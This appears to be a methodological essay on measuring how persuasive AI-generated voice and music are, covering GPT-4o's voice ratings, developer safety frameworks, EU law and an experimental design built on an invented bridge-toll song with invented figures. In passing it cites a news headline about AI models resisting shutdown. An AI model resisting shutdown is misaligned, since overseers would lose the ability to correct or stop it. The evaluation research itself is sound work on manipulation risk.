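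OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as a low risk for persuasion and its text as marginally medium. The two ratings came from different tests, so they don't show that the model was more persuasive in writing than in speech. For text, OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers and measured opinions on political topics. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writing in three of twelve comparisons. For voice, OpenAI compared the model with human voices and measured party preference.

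Because the ratings compare AI with humans in each medium, they can't show what sound adds. Suppose a human article moves opinion by 4 points and a human recording moves it by 6. If an AI article matches the human article and an AI recording has 78% of the human recording's effect, the AI article moves opinion by 4 points and the AI recording by 4.7. The AI's speech would be more persuasive than its text, even though the AI would look weaker in speech when each is compared with a human.

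The test also included no songs. OpenAI had built filters to block output containing music, and for the limited early release of its voice mode it instructed the model not to sing at all. It did this to avoid reproducing copyrighted material, so the restriction is not evidence of how persuasive singing might be.

Before the release, outside testers got the model to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud. They worried that these might be more persuasive in speech than in text, particularly if the model was told to speak emotively or emphatically. The persuasion test partly addressed this concern by comparing the model with human speakers, but OpenAI does not describe comparing emphatic with flat delivery. In most of its other safety tests of the voice, OpenAI scored only the words of the reply, so tone could not affect the result.

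The finding that AI clips were less persuasive than human ones may also be out of date. In the same document, GPT-4o's writing was no more persuasive overall than professional writing, but by the later UK experiments, AI models were beating elite debaters in text conversations. Generated voices may have improved similarly.

### Developers' frameworks and EU law

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice, persuasion was one of four risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe dangers from its models. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would instead rely on measures such as its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that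 OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to comply with Californian and European rules, brought back manipulation as a risk category. The framework defines three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for example, but none for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing beforehand. Monitoring might uncover someone using a model to write propaganda lyrics for a network of fake accounts. But it has no control group, so it can't show whether the songs changed anyone's mind.

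Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out capability levels that call for extra precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new level concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The category remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

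King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes this level as covering direct interactions between people and AI. A listener who plays a generated song on Spotify isn't interacting with the AI that made it, so this level may not cover the song. King, who works at Google DeepMind, also writes that the company's research will next cover audio, video and image inputs. An input is usually what a user gives a model, such as a voice message, so the research may cover spoken conversations but not the songs a model produces.

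Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal or manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition depends on the technique and the harm, so audio is not exempt. An ordinary campaign song would be hard to call subliminal, though, because listeners can hear what it says. To show that a song was manipulative and harmful, a regulator would probably need evidence of its effect on listeners, which current evaluations don't provide.

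The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is voluntary and accompanies the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter would probably not cover a company that makes only a music generator, even if millions of people heard its songs.

### What the evaluations leave out

The table shows which features of listening to a campaign song each evaluation included. "Delay" means the researchers surveyed people again at least a week later, and "behaviour" means they recorded a commitment or action as well as an opinion.

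| Evaluation | Sound | Music | Repeated exposure | Memory | Delay | Low attention | Chosen listening | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | No | No | No | No | One month | No | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | No | No | No | No | Five to ten months | No | No | Donations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Signatures, donations |
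| Chen and colleagues | Only in the human video | Not tested | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Petition and money commitments |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o's voice | Yes | No | No | No | One week | No | No | No |

None of the academic experiments with AI voices shows how much the voice adds to the same words in text, so they don't fill the first gap. The lack of repeated exposure may matter even more. Some participants in the UK studies had several conversations, but the researchers did not test the effect of hearing the same message repeatedly. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues say that future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. People normally hear a song many times, and this repetition might maintain an effect that would otherwise disappear within a week.

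None of the evaluations tested whether people remembered the message, so if an effect fades, researchers can't tell whether people forgot the arguments or stopped finding them convincing. A campaign would need to know which, because playing the song more often might help if the driver from the bridge example had forgotten the line about night buses, but not if she remembered it and had decided that the council would never run them.

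Participants also gave the messages more attention than people usually give a song. They had to read at least some of what the chatbot wrote in order to reply, whereas someone who hears a jingle while making breakfast may take in only a few words. The evaluations could therefore overstate the effect of a message that people half hear. But distracted listeners may also think of fewer objections.

Participants did not choose the message. In some studies, they could end the conversation after two exchanges, but the researchers had already decided what the chatbot would argue. In daily life, opponents of a toll could skip a song supporting it, and supporters could replay it. Making everyone listen once might therefore overstate the song's effect on opponents and understate its effect on supporters.

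These omissions could bias the results in either direction, so an evaluator can't estimate a song's effect by applying a standard adjustment to the result for text.

### The case for testing text first

Evaluators had good reasons to start with text. It is cheap to test, and a text conversation lets an AI use what may be its greatest advantage, producing many relevant facts quickly. In the study of 19 models, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

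The study of expert persuaders supports this explanation. The AI normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. With those limits, the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

A song has little room for facts. The bridge song's chorus makes two claims, one about the price and one about the buses, and repeating it adds no new ones. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to focus on information. At 0.3 points per claim, having 23 fewer claims would make the song about 7 points less persuasive. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing conversations with one another, but it suggests that a song would need some other source of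 persuasive power to match a good chatbot.

The evidence that facts persuade people is less consistent than these results suggest. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to focus on information and found no overall benefit. It seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect was 11 percentage points with the instruction and 20 without it. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not change attitudes significantly more than others. In the petition experiments, providing facts about the issue was the least effective way to get people to sign.

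Facts may explain most of the differences in how persuasive text conversations are, but we can't tell from those conversations how much a melody contributes, because none of them had one. Facts might be the best way to persuade someone who is reading and replying, while a song might work through familiarity or mood.

Audio may also reach more people than a chatbot does, which weakens the case for concentrating on text. Hackenburg and colleagues caution in all three papers that people may be unwilling to have long political conversations with an AI unless someone pays them. Listening to a song takes much less effort. Suppose 5,000 people in the county around the bridge discuss the toll with a chatbot and each becomes 10 points more favourable, while 100,000 hear the song and each becomes 1 point more favourable. The song would have twice the total effect (100,000 points compared with 50,000)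 despite being a tenth as persuasive per person.

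## How can an experiment isolate what the music adds?

Comparing a song with a written message can show which persuades people more, but not whether the music is the reason. To isolate the music's effect, an evaluator needs several versions of the same message that differ in as few ways as possible.

### Six groups and one message

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what music adds to the case for the two-dollar bridge toll. The evaluator writes a 120-word lyric that includes the line about the buses, and sets it to music. The words take 48 seconds to say at a normal speed and 84 seconds to sing. The evaluator then randomly divides residents of the town into six groups. One group gets no message and just answers questions about the toll. The other five each get one of these versions, once a day for ten days:

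- Text: the lyric on a screen.
- Ordinary speech: a 48-second recording of someone saying the lyric.
- Paced speech: the same words, spoken slowly enough to last 84 seconds.
- Song: the lyric with its melody and accompaniment.
- Unrelated song: the same singer, melody and accompaniment, with lyrics about something else.

The paced speech is necessary because singing gives people more time to take in each word. The unrelated song shows the music's effect without the message, since music has associations of its own. Karbanova and Cui (2026), in *Music speaks louder than lyrics*, played songs to 50 people and timed how quickly they recognised words on a screen. People responded faster to words related to the music than to words related to the lyrics. In separate ratings, lyrics seemed to dampen the music's emotional effect. Experimenters therefore have a reason to change the lyrics instead of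 removing them, since an instrumental version might create a stronger mood than the song.

A single set of unrelated lyrics could have an effect of its own. A song about walking home in the rain, for example, might make people want night buses. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, recommend averaging over many control texts when researchers don't know what effects any one might have, and they used a language model to write 5,000. An evaluator with a music generator could similarly divide the unrelated-song group among a dozen sets of lyrics.

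The table shows invented average attitudes to the toll, from 0 to 100.

| Group | Just after the ten days | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 40 | 40 |
| Text | 48 | 42 |
| Ordinary speech | 47 | 42 |
| Paced speech | 46 | 43 |
| Song | 45 | 45 |
| Unrelated song | 41 | 40 |

Subtracting one average from another gives an estimate of what each difference between the versions contributes.

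| What the evaluator wants to know | Subtraction | Just after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the written message works | Text − no message | 8 | 2 |
| What hearing the words adds to reading them | Ordinary speech − text | −1 | 0 |
| What a slower pace adds | Paced speech − ordinary speech | −1 | 1 |
| What singing and accompaniment add | Song − paced speech | −1 | 2 |
| The practical difference between the formats | Song − text | −3 | 3 |
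| What the music does without the message | Unrelated song − no message | 1 | 0 |
| What the message adds to the music | Song − unrelated song | 4 | 5 |

Just after the ten days, the text's effect is 8 points and the song's is 5. Four weeks later, the text's effect has fallen to 2 points while the song's is still 5, so the song leads by 3. The text would therefore be the better choice for a campaign if the vote were tomorrow, but the song would be better if it were a month away. An evaluator who had tested only these two versions might credit the music with the song's entire 3-point lead. The other groups suggest that singing and accompaniment account for 2 of those points and the slower pace for 1. With real data, differences this small could easily be due to chance unless the groups were large.

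The evaluator can also check whether the song has a larger effect than the separate effects of its words and music added together. After four weeks, the paced speech had raised support by 3 points and the unrelated song by none, but the song had raised it by 5, which is 2 points more than the sum. Just after the ten days, the song had also raised support by 5 points, but this was less than the 7-point sum of the separate effects, perhaps because people were still working out the song's words.

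The song's later lead could come from people continuing to play it. To isolate the effect of the original ten hearings, the evaluator should remove access to all the versions after the tenth day. Leaving them available and counting the replays would better predict what would happen in a real campaign.

Singing and accompaniment still change together in this design. An unaccompanied song would help separate them, and a chant would show how much of the effect comes from rhythm alone. Both groups would require more participants, so an evaluator might add them only after finding that the song outperforms paced speech.

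### What the evaluator can and can't hold equal

The words are the easiest thing to hold equal. The lyric has to fit the tune, so the evaluator should write the song first and use its exact words, including every repeat of the chorus, in the other versions. But a printed lyric makes a poor leaflet, so a song could be more persuasive than its printed lyric and still less persuasive than a good leaflet. A campaign deciding how to spend its money should therefore add a group that reads the best leaflet it can write.

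Matching the duration is difficult. If software stretches the speech, the speaker may sound slurred, and if the speaker adds long pauses, listeners have more time to think of objections. Either could make the paced speech less persuasive and so exaggerate the effect of the music. The evaluator can ask separate listeners how natural several versions sound and use the most natural one. For the text group, the lyric can stay on the screen for 84 seconds, but many people will finish reading in half that time and stop paying attention.

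Ideally, the same person would record both the spoken and sung versions. *Sound Matters* (Kuchinke and Rösch, 2026) shows how hard it is to change only one part of a recording. Oxoby had earlier compared the AC/DC singers Bon Scott and Brian Johnson by playing people a different song by each, so any effect could have come from the song. Kuchinke and Rösch repeated this comparison and added one in which both men sang "High Voltage". Their 184 participants then decided how to split $10 with a stranger and what share they would accept. They found no consistent effect of the singer. Even with the same song, Kuchinke and Rösch had to use live recordings from different years, and they deliberately did not adjust the loudness or crowd noise, so a clear effect might have come from the crowd.

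An evaluator can't fully equalise production quality, because a song includes instrumental playing that a spoken recording lacks. The best approach is to record the speech as professionally as the song and to test songs of varying quality. The evaluator also can't control listeners' taste. Random assignment gives each group about the same share of people who like folk music, but it doesn't change whether the others like a folk song. The results therefore apply to the genre and audience tested.

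Taste in music may matter less than expected. When Stammer and colleagues considered several listener characteristics together, attitudes to AI significantly predicted how much people liked generated music, but musical preferences did not. An evaluator should ask about both before playing any music, so that it can't influence the answers.

### Whether people heard the words

People often mishear sung words. In *Comparison of Word Intelligibility in Spoken and Sung Phrases* (Collister and Huron, 2008), 20 music students listened to unaccompanied singers and typed the last word of each phrase. They got 26.3% of the sung words wrong, compared with 3.6% of the spoken ones. At those rates, someone who heard the 120-word bridge lyric once would miss about 32 words if it were sung and 4 if it were spoken.

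The real figures could be better or worse. Collister and Huron used classical melodies and gave listeners no context to help them guess the word, whereas someone who knows the song is about a bridge can guess a lot. But their singers were unaccompanied, and instruments can make words harder to hear.

If people can't make out the words, a song may fail to persuade for a reason that has little to do with how persuasive music is. An evaluator should therefore first check that the lyrics are intelligible. Roa-Dabike, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *The Cadenza lyric intelligibility prediction (CLIP) dataset*, provide a ready-made method. They played 111 people short excerpts from songs they were unlikely to know, twice each, and scored the share of words they typed correctly. One listener, hearing a version that simulated moderate hearing loss, typed "sorry I let you down if I let you down" as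 "Sorry, a let's keep sound, a let's keep sound" and scored three words out of ten. The evaluator should run this test on separate listeners, because typing out the lyrics would make the main participants study the song.

The researchers also looked for people who weren't trying. Each participant heard 100 excerpts and could enter "xxx" if they recognised nothing. The average participant did this 18 times, but 13 people did it at least 40 times, possibly because they had poor headphones or little patience.

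If the bridge song scores much lower than the speech, the evaluator can generate a clearer version or show captions. Captions let people read the words as well as hear them, so people hearing the speech need them too. For the practical comparison between a song and a text, leaving the song as it is makes more sense, because some listeners would also mishear the words in a real campaign.

The main experiment needs its own checks. Before the evaluator assigns groups, every participant should type a number they hear in a recording, including those who will end up in the text group. The software can then record how many seconds of each version people play. After rating the toll, people in the message groups should answer a simple question, such as what the money would pay for.

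The evaluator should keep everyone in the main comparison, including people who get this question wrong, and use the answers to help explain the result. Suppose 95% of readers and 70% of song listeners answer correctly. Removing the others would leave nearly all the readers but only the more attentive listeners, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### Forced, chosen and background listening

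Most research on AI persuasion measures how attitudes change when people have no choice about seeing a message, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. But when people can choose, those who play a song about the toll probably already liked the idea.

de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, combined the two approaches. They first asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated tasks, they randomly gave half of them one of the three articles and let the other half choose. The Fox article opposed legalising marijuana, the MSNBC article supported it, and the Food Network article was about groceries.

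Among people who could choose, those who consistently preferred Fox were 16 points more conservative on drug policy, on a 0 to 100 scale, than those who consistently preferred MSNBC. When articles were assigned at random, the Fox article made readers only about 4 points more conservative than the MSNBC article did, even among those who would have preferred to read about groceries. Most of the 16-point gap therefore reflects who chose each article rather than the article's effect on them.

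The same design would work for the bridge song. Residents would say whether they prefer to hear a song about the toll, a spoken message about it or an ordinary pop song. The evaluator would then assign some of them a recording at random and let the others choose. If the song mostly persuades people who would never have played it, a test that assigns everyone a recording will overstate its effect on a streaming service. Such a test might still predict the effect in a supermarket, where shoppers don't choose the music.

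The evaluator needs to record what people choose as well as what they say they would choose. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes research in which 88% of people said they preferred human-made music, but after less than a minute of listening, they rated an AI-generated song as highly as the same song with a "human-made" label. The experiment on vaccine information in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) also asked people for their preferences before random assignment and gave them a reason to answer honestly.

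Giving participants a realistic choice can make a study expensive. When de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues offered several entertainment options in a trial run, so many people chose entertainment that the full study would have needed far more participants than they could afford. A song about a bridge toll would likewise compete with every other song on the service.

Background listening needs a separate test. The evaluator could ask residents to sort photographs for ten minutes while a radio programme plays, with the bridge song, the paced speech or an unrelated song in the middle. Residents would not be told to listen and could not skip anything. The song might do better here than in a forced-listening test, because people may put up with a tune more easily than with slow, repetitive speech.

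Online, people may also hear only a small part of a song. *Sonic Contagion and the Typologies of Hate on TikTok* (Huether, 2026) describes how a song praising Hitler, released by the rapper Ye in May 2025, continued to spread after Spotify and SoundCloud removed it within hours. TikTok users played its 25-second chorus as background audio for other people's videos, and one user put it over footage of Orthodox Jewish men dancing at a wedding.

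Huether argues that this kind of spread is "indifferent to belief", since people may reuse a sound as a joke or without knowing where it came from. Huether interprets examples from TikTok and other platforms and doesn't measure anyone's attitudes, so the article can't show whether hearing the chorus made people more antisemitic. But it shows that a test of the full song could miss the version most people hear.

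An evaluator could put ten seconds of the bridge chorus behind a video of a dog chasing a duck, with no title or campaign name, and show a control group the same video with a different tune. Without the verses, people might not realise that the two dollars pay for the buses. Opponents could also use the clip to mock the toll.

### Offering a song without making people listen

A campaign can offer people a song, but usually can't make them play it. To measure the effect of offering it, the evaluator could randomly add the bridge song to half of the residents' playlists and an unrelated song to the others', and let everyone skip. The key comparison is between everyone offered the bridge song and everyone offered the unrelated one, whether or not they listened.

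Suppose support for the toll averages 41 among people offered the bridge song and 40 among the others, and 25% of those offered it listen. Offering the song raised average support by 1 point. If it had no effect on people who skipped it, the whole increase came from the quarter who listened:

effect of hearing the song = effect of offering it / share who heard it = 1 / 0.25 = 4 points

This figure applies only to people who listen when they have the choice, and the song might affect those who skip it differently. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the other half hears the song from a neighbour, and that seeing the title alone changes no one's mind. Dividing by 0.25 makes the margin of error for the effect of listening four times as large as the margin for the effect of the offer.

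Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, used this approach with video. They built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. One in five had to watch whatever appeared, and the rest could skip videos. Some participants' feeds contained only videos unrelated to China or politics, while others included videos from pro-China influencers or Chinese state media.

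Among people who could skip, those offered the influencers' videos became more favourable to China, and those offered state media became less favourable. But the two groups watched almost the same share of each video on average, 28% for influencers and 27% for state media. An evaluator who measured only viewing time would have thought the two kinds of video equally effective.

The researchers also estimated that, on a 0 to 100 scale, each extra minute of the influencers' videos raised favourability by about 3 points and each extra minute of state media lowered it by about 2. These estimates assume that a feed affects people only through the minutes they watch, but someone who sees a state broadcaster's logo and immediately swipes away might still be annoyed.

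### Testing a generator

Testing one song measures that song's effect but gives little evidence about the program that made it. To test a generator, the evaluator should write the prompts before hearing any results and use the same ones for every generator. For example, ten prompts could ask for songs about the toll in different genres, and the evaluator could generate twenty songs from each prompt. If the aim is to test the music, every song should use the same lyric, because a generator that writes its own words might make a more persuasive song just by including a better argument.

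The evaluator also needs to decide in advance which songs to test. Picking one of the twenty at random shows what a typical user would get, while the best one shows what a determined campaign could achieve. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's rule was to use the first track, unedited. Neither the person generating the music nor the human producer could hear what the other had made.

The evaluator should pick the best song with one group of listeners and measure its effect with another. Suppose all twenty songs really raise support by 2 points, and chance typically moves each estimate by 3 points in either direction. With only one group, the song with the highest estimate will appear to raise support by nearly 8 points on average, although it is no better than the others.

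Songs already in circulation need a different rule. Incerti and colleagues drew real videos at random, giving those with more views a higher chance of selection. They then removed videos that were unsuitable, not in English or not about China, which left 67 from influencers and 89 from state media. An evaluator could sample from a catalogue of propaganda songs in the same way, using play counts. If a generator being tested refuses some prompts, say three of the ten, the evaluator should report this alongside the effect of the songs it did produce.

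Human musicians should get the same brief and lyric as the generator, so that the evaluator can tell whether the generator is unusually persuasive or whether any competent song would persuade as well. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* provides a model for this comparison. Its three experiments, with 4,829 participants in total, tested messages written by AI and by people against a neutral message. The AI and human messages changed attitudes about equally. Without the neutral message, equal results could have meant that neither had any effect.

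The rule for choosing which songs to test should usually be the same for AI and human music. Comparing the best of twenty generated songs with a band's only attempt is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know what a fixed budget can buy, but it isn't a fair test of whether AI writes more persuasive music.

### Songs that outlast the experiment

Experiments on persuasion try to change people's minds, so researchers usually explain afterwards what they did and why. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing participants real harm would be indefensible. They used invented charities, investment funds and food supplements, and ended with a video, a written explanation and a quiz that everyone had to take. Incerti and colleagues, who used real propaganda, warned people that they might see content from the Chinese government and offered opposing views afterwards.

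Music makes it harder to correct a false claim after an experiment. A researcher can tell a participant that a song's claim about buses was false, but can't make her forget the tune. If the chorus keeps coming back to her, she may keep rehearsing the claim long after she has forgotten the correction. Ten days of exposure could make this more likely, but a single hearing would reveal little about how campaign songs work.

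The delayed test also conflicts with correcting false claims promptly. If the evaluator corrects a false claim on the tenth day, the answers four weeks later will partly reflect the correction. If the evaluator waits, people spend those four weeks believing something untrue, and those who drop out may never hear the correction.

The simplest solution is to use true claims. A song could teach residents the real time of the last bus, which few may know, and nobody would be worse off for remembering it. To measure attitudes, the evaluator could describe a real proposal accurately and play songs for and against it to equal numbers of people, to avoid pushing the town in one direction before a vote. An invented toll in an invented town would be safer still, but people may change their minds more easily about a toll that doesn't affect them.

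A harmless substitute, such as a song about buses, can't show how people would respond to a song that dehumanises an enemy, because many listeners would reject that message or switch the song off. But it would be hard to justify playing people hateful songs for ten days to find out.

Before agreeing to take part, people should know that they will hear political music repeatedly and that it may get stuck in their heads. They should be able to stop at any time, and the final survey should ask whether the tune is still bothering them. The evaluator should keep the songs inside the study's app and off public streaming services, where they could spread to people who never agreed to hear them.

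## Which outcomes should be scored, when, and with how many people?

The most useful single score for a campaign song is people's attitude to the policy four weeks after they last heard the song. Other scores help explain that result. Detecting a 2-point difference between one song and its spoken version takes about 900 people in each group, and a conclusion about songs in general takes more people and dozens of songs. Software might replace some listeners, but nobody appears to have checked any such program against actual changes in listeners' opinions.

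### A schedule for the bridge song

Residents in the bridge experiment hear or read their version of the message once a day for ten days. The evaluator can survey them four times.

| Outcome | Before | Straight after | One week later | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the toll | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Belief that the toll would pay for night buses | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
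| Free recall, cued recall and recognition | No | One in ten | Another one in ten | The rest |
| Memory of the source | No | One in ten | Another one in ten | The rest |
| Earworm reports | No | No | Phone prompts during the week | One question |
| Signing a petition | No | No | No | Everyone |

One survey isn't enough because an effect could shrink or grow over time. Carbone and Vandenbosch write that reactions to music may be strongest in the short term, but beliefs may take longer to change.

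The belief question should name the claim in the lyric, and a second question should cover something the song never mentions, such as whether the toll would reduce traffic. If both ratings rise by 5 points, listeners have probably become more favourable to the toll in general, and the line about the buses may have had no specific effect.

Each person takes the memory tests only once because recalling a claim can make it more convincing, so a test after one week could raise belief three weeks later. Moore and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking people for their beliefs can also change their behaviour and may encourage them to settle on an answer. The evaluator can check for this by having some residents skip the two middle surveys.

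Within each survey, the opinion questions should come first, followed by free recall, cued recall and recognition, because each memory test reveals more of the lyric than the one before. The survey should end with the source question, "Where did you come across this claim?" A resident who remembers the line about the buses but now thinks the council announced it may trust it more than she trusted the song.

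In earworm prompts, researchers should ask whether any music is playing in the person's head, without naming the song. They should also ask which words go with it, because the group that heard the unrelated song also knows the tune.

The evaluator should choose in advance which action that takes money or effort to measure, because different actions can give different results. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first petition experiment, persuasive conversations made participants 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep a donation with the organisation behind the petition instead of switching it to another charity. But in a task where people could raise money by clicking up to 100 times, the conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. If the petition is offered only in the last survey, signing it cannot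 influence later answers.

The evaluator should also name the main outcome and comparison in advance. With eight outcomes and the seven subtractions described earlier, the last survey alone allows up to 56 comparisons. About three of them would be statistically significant by chance even if none of the versions had any effect.

### Scoring recognition

Suppose people who heard the song say yes to 80% of the lines they heard and 20% of new ones, while people who heard the speech say yes to 70% and 10%. The song group recognises more of the real lines, but d-prime, which is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate, gives a different order:

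song: 0.842 − (−0.842) = 1.68

speech: 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81

The song's listeners therefore have more hits but slightly worse memory. They are more likely to say yes to any line, perhaps because any line that fits the tune feels familiar. To make the test fair, the new lines should match the old ones in rhyme and number of syllables, and both groups should see the same list.

The formula doesn't work if someone recognises every old line, because z of 100% is infinite. A common solution is to add half a hit to the score and one line to the total, so ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

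### The number of people

In the invented results, the song led the paced speech by 2 points after four weeks. The number of people needed to detect such a difference depends on how much their ratings vary:

people per group = 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a standard deviation of 25 points, each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450 people.

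Surveying people before the experiment greatly reduces this number, because much of the variation comes from opinions they already held. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the first accounts for 64% of the variation in the last. Adjusting for it leaves 36%, so each group needs 882 people. Subtracting each person's first rating from their last instead would require 980.

A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic for surveys more than five weeks apart. At 0.6, each group would need 1,568 people.

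Some people will also drop out. If 30% do, the evaluator has to recruit 1,260 people per group to finish with 882, or 7,560 for all six groups. Recruiting more people doesn't help if the song drives some of them away. Suppose half the song group rates the toll at 20 and half at 60, for an average of 40. If 40% of the opponents and 20% of the supporters leave, the average among those who stay is about 43, although nobody has changed their mind. Adjusting for the first rating would correct this error, but not one caused by something the evaluator didn't measure, such as how much the tune annoyed people.

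Measuring petition signatures requires larger groups, because there is no earlier signature to adjust for. If 20% of the speech group signs, 882 people per group are enough to detect a difference of five to six percentage points. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 6,500 per group.

### Why one song is not enough

With 882 people per group, an evaluator can measure one song's effect fairly well. But another song with the same lyric might have a different effect, so the result is weak evidence about songs in general.

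Suppose the difference between a song and its paced speech varies from song to song with a standard deviation of 3 points. The evaluator tests 20 songs, each paired with a spoken version of the same length, and divides the 882 people in each group among them. The uncertainty now has two sources:

standard error = √(2 × 225 / 882 + 9 / 20) = √(0.51 + 0.45) ≈ 0.98

The 225 is what remains of the original 625 after adjusting for the first survey, and the 9 is 3 squared. If songs score 2 points higher than speech on average, the experiment has only about a 53% chance of detecting the difference. With one song, the standard error is about 3.1 points.

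An ordinary analysis of one song leaves out the second source and gives a standard error of 0.71. If songs have no advantage over speech on average, an evaluator who picks one song at random will still find a statistically significant difference, in either direction, about 65% of the time. The difference may be real for that song, but it would be wrong to generalize it to other songs.

The table shows how many people must finish in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points.

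| Songs | People per group |
|---|---|
| 17 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 20 | About 7,500 |
| 40 | About 1,580 |
| 80 | About 1,130 |
| 200 | About 970 |

Adding songs is therefore much more efficient than adding people. Recording 80 songs would once have been too expensive for most researchers, but they can now generate them cheaply.

Evidence from other persuasive messages suggests that 3 points may even be too low. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The typical choice made little difference on average, with a median r of about 0.10. But the results varied so much that for 28 of the 30 choices, the range expected for a new study included both positive and negative effects.

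None of the 30 choices was between song and speech, but one was between faster and slower speech, which matters for the paced version. Faster speech was slightly more persuasive on average (r = 0.07), though not significantly different from zero. A new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.39 to 0.50.

Across all 30 choices, effects typically ranged from about −0.16 to 0.37. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard deviation of effects between studies would be about 7 points. If the effects of songs varied that much, the evaluator would need at least 97 songs. With 200 songs, the evaluator would need about 1,700 people per group. Effects may vary less between tunes for one lyric, because the studies in the review also differed in their topics and audiences.

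O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that most experiments use a single message of each kind. They compare this to studying the difference between men and women by measuring one man and one woman. They recommend using several pairs of messages and an analysis that allows the effect to vary between pairs.

If every song uses the same lyric, the result applies only to musical settings of that lyric. To learn whether music helps political messages in general, the evaluator would also have to vary the message.

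The songs should differ from existing music as well as from one another. Generators sometimes reproduce music from their training data, and *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers measure how often this happens. A copied tune could give a song an advantage because some listeners would already know it. The tutorial mentions programs for detecting plagiarised melodies, which an evaluator could use to screen the songs.

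### Does memory carry the change in attitude?

If a song improves both memory and attitudes, people may not have changed their minds because they remembered the words. Finding that those who remember more also changed more wouldn't settle this, because such a correlation can arise even when memory has no effect on attitudes.

Suppose half the song group often travels home late. These people listen closely to a song about night buses, so 80% remember the chorus, and their support rises by 8 points whether they remember it or not. Among the others, 40% remember it and support rises by 2 points, again whether or not they remember it. Across the whole group, support rises by 6 points among people who remember the chorus and 3.5 among those who don't. This 2.5-point gap arises only because people interested in buses were both more likely to remember the chorus and more persuaded by the song.

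Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the evaluator decides who hears the song but not who remembers it. A standard mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, can produce the same error. In this example, 60% of the song group remembers the chorus. If 30% of the speech group does, the analysis multiplies the 30-percentage-point difference in memory by the 2.5-point gap and attributes 0.75 points of the song's effect to memory, when the correct figure is zero.

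The causation could also run the other way, since people who come to like the toll may pay more attention to the song afterwards. Measuring memory before the change in attitude would help rule this out, but an interest in buses could still explain both the memory and the change in attitude.

The closest evidence from AI persuasion has a similar weakness. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, average self-reported learning correlated at 0.87 with the effect on attitudes and −0.15 with the effect on signing. The second experiment gave almost the same figures. This fits the idea that information changes attitudes, but the versions also differed in other ways, and people may not remember what they felt they learned. They may also say they learned more because the conversation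 convinced them.

A better test would vary how well people remember the song after they have all heard it. After the ten days, the evaluator could randomly assign some of the song group to complete the line "Two dollars at the bridge, and ..." every few days, and others to take an equally long quiz about an unrelated lyric. If the first group remembers the song better and becomes more favourable to the toll, memory is a more plausible cause. The quiz might also work by reminding people that the toll exists, so a third group could answer questions about the toll that don't involve the lyric.

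The evaluator could also try to weaken some listeners' memory of the original chorus by teaching them new words to the same tune. If they forget it but remain just as favourable to the toll, remembering the words was probably not necessary for the effect to last.

These experiments need many people. If the quiz raises the share of people who remember the chorus by 20 percentage points, and remembering it raises support by 5 points, the average difference is only 1 point. Detecting that would take about 3,500 people in each half, even if scores on the first survey correlate at 0.8 with scores on the last.

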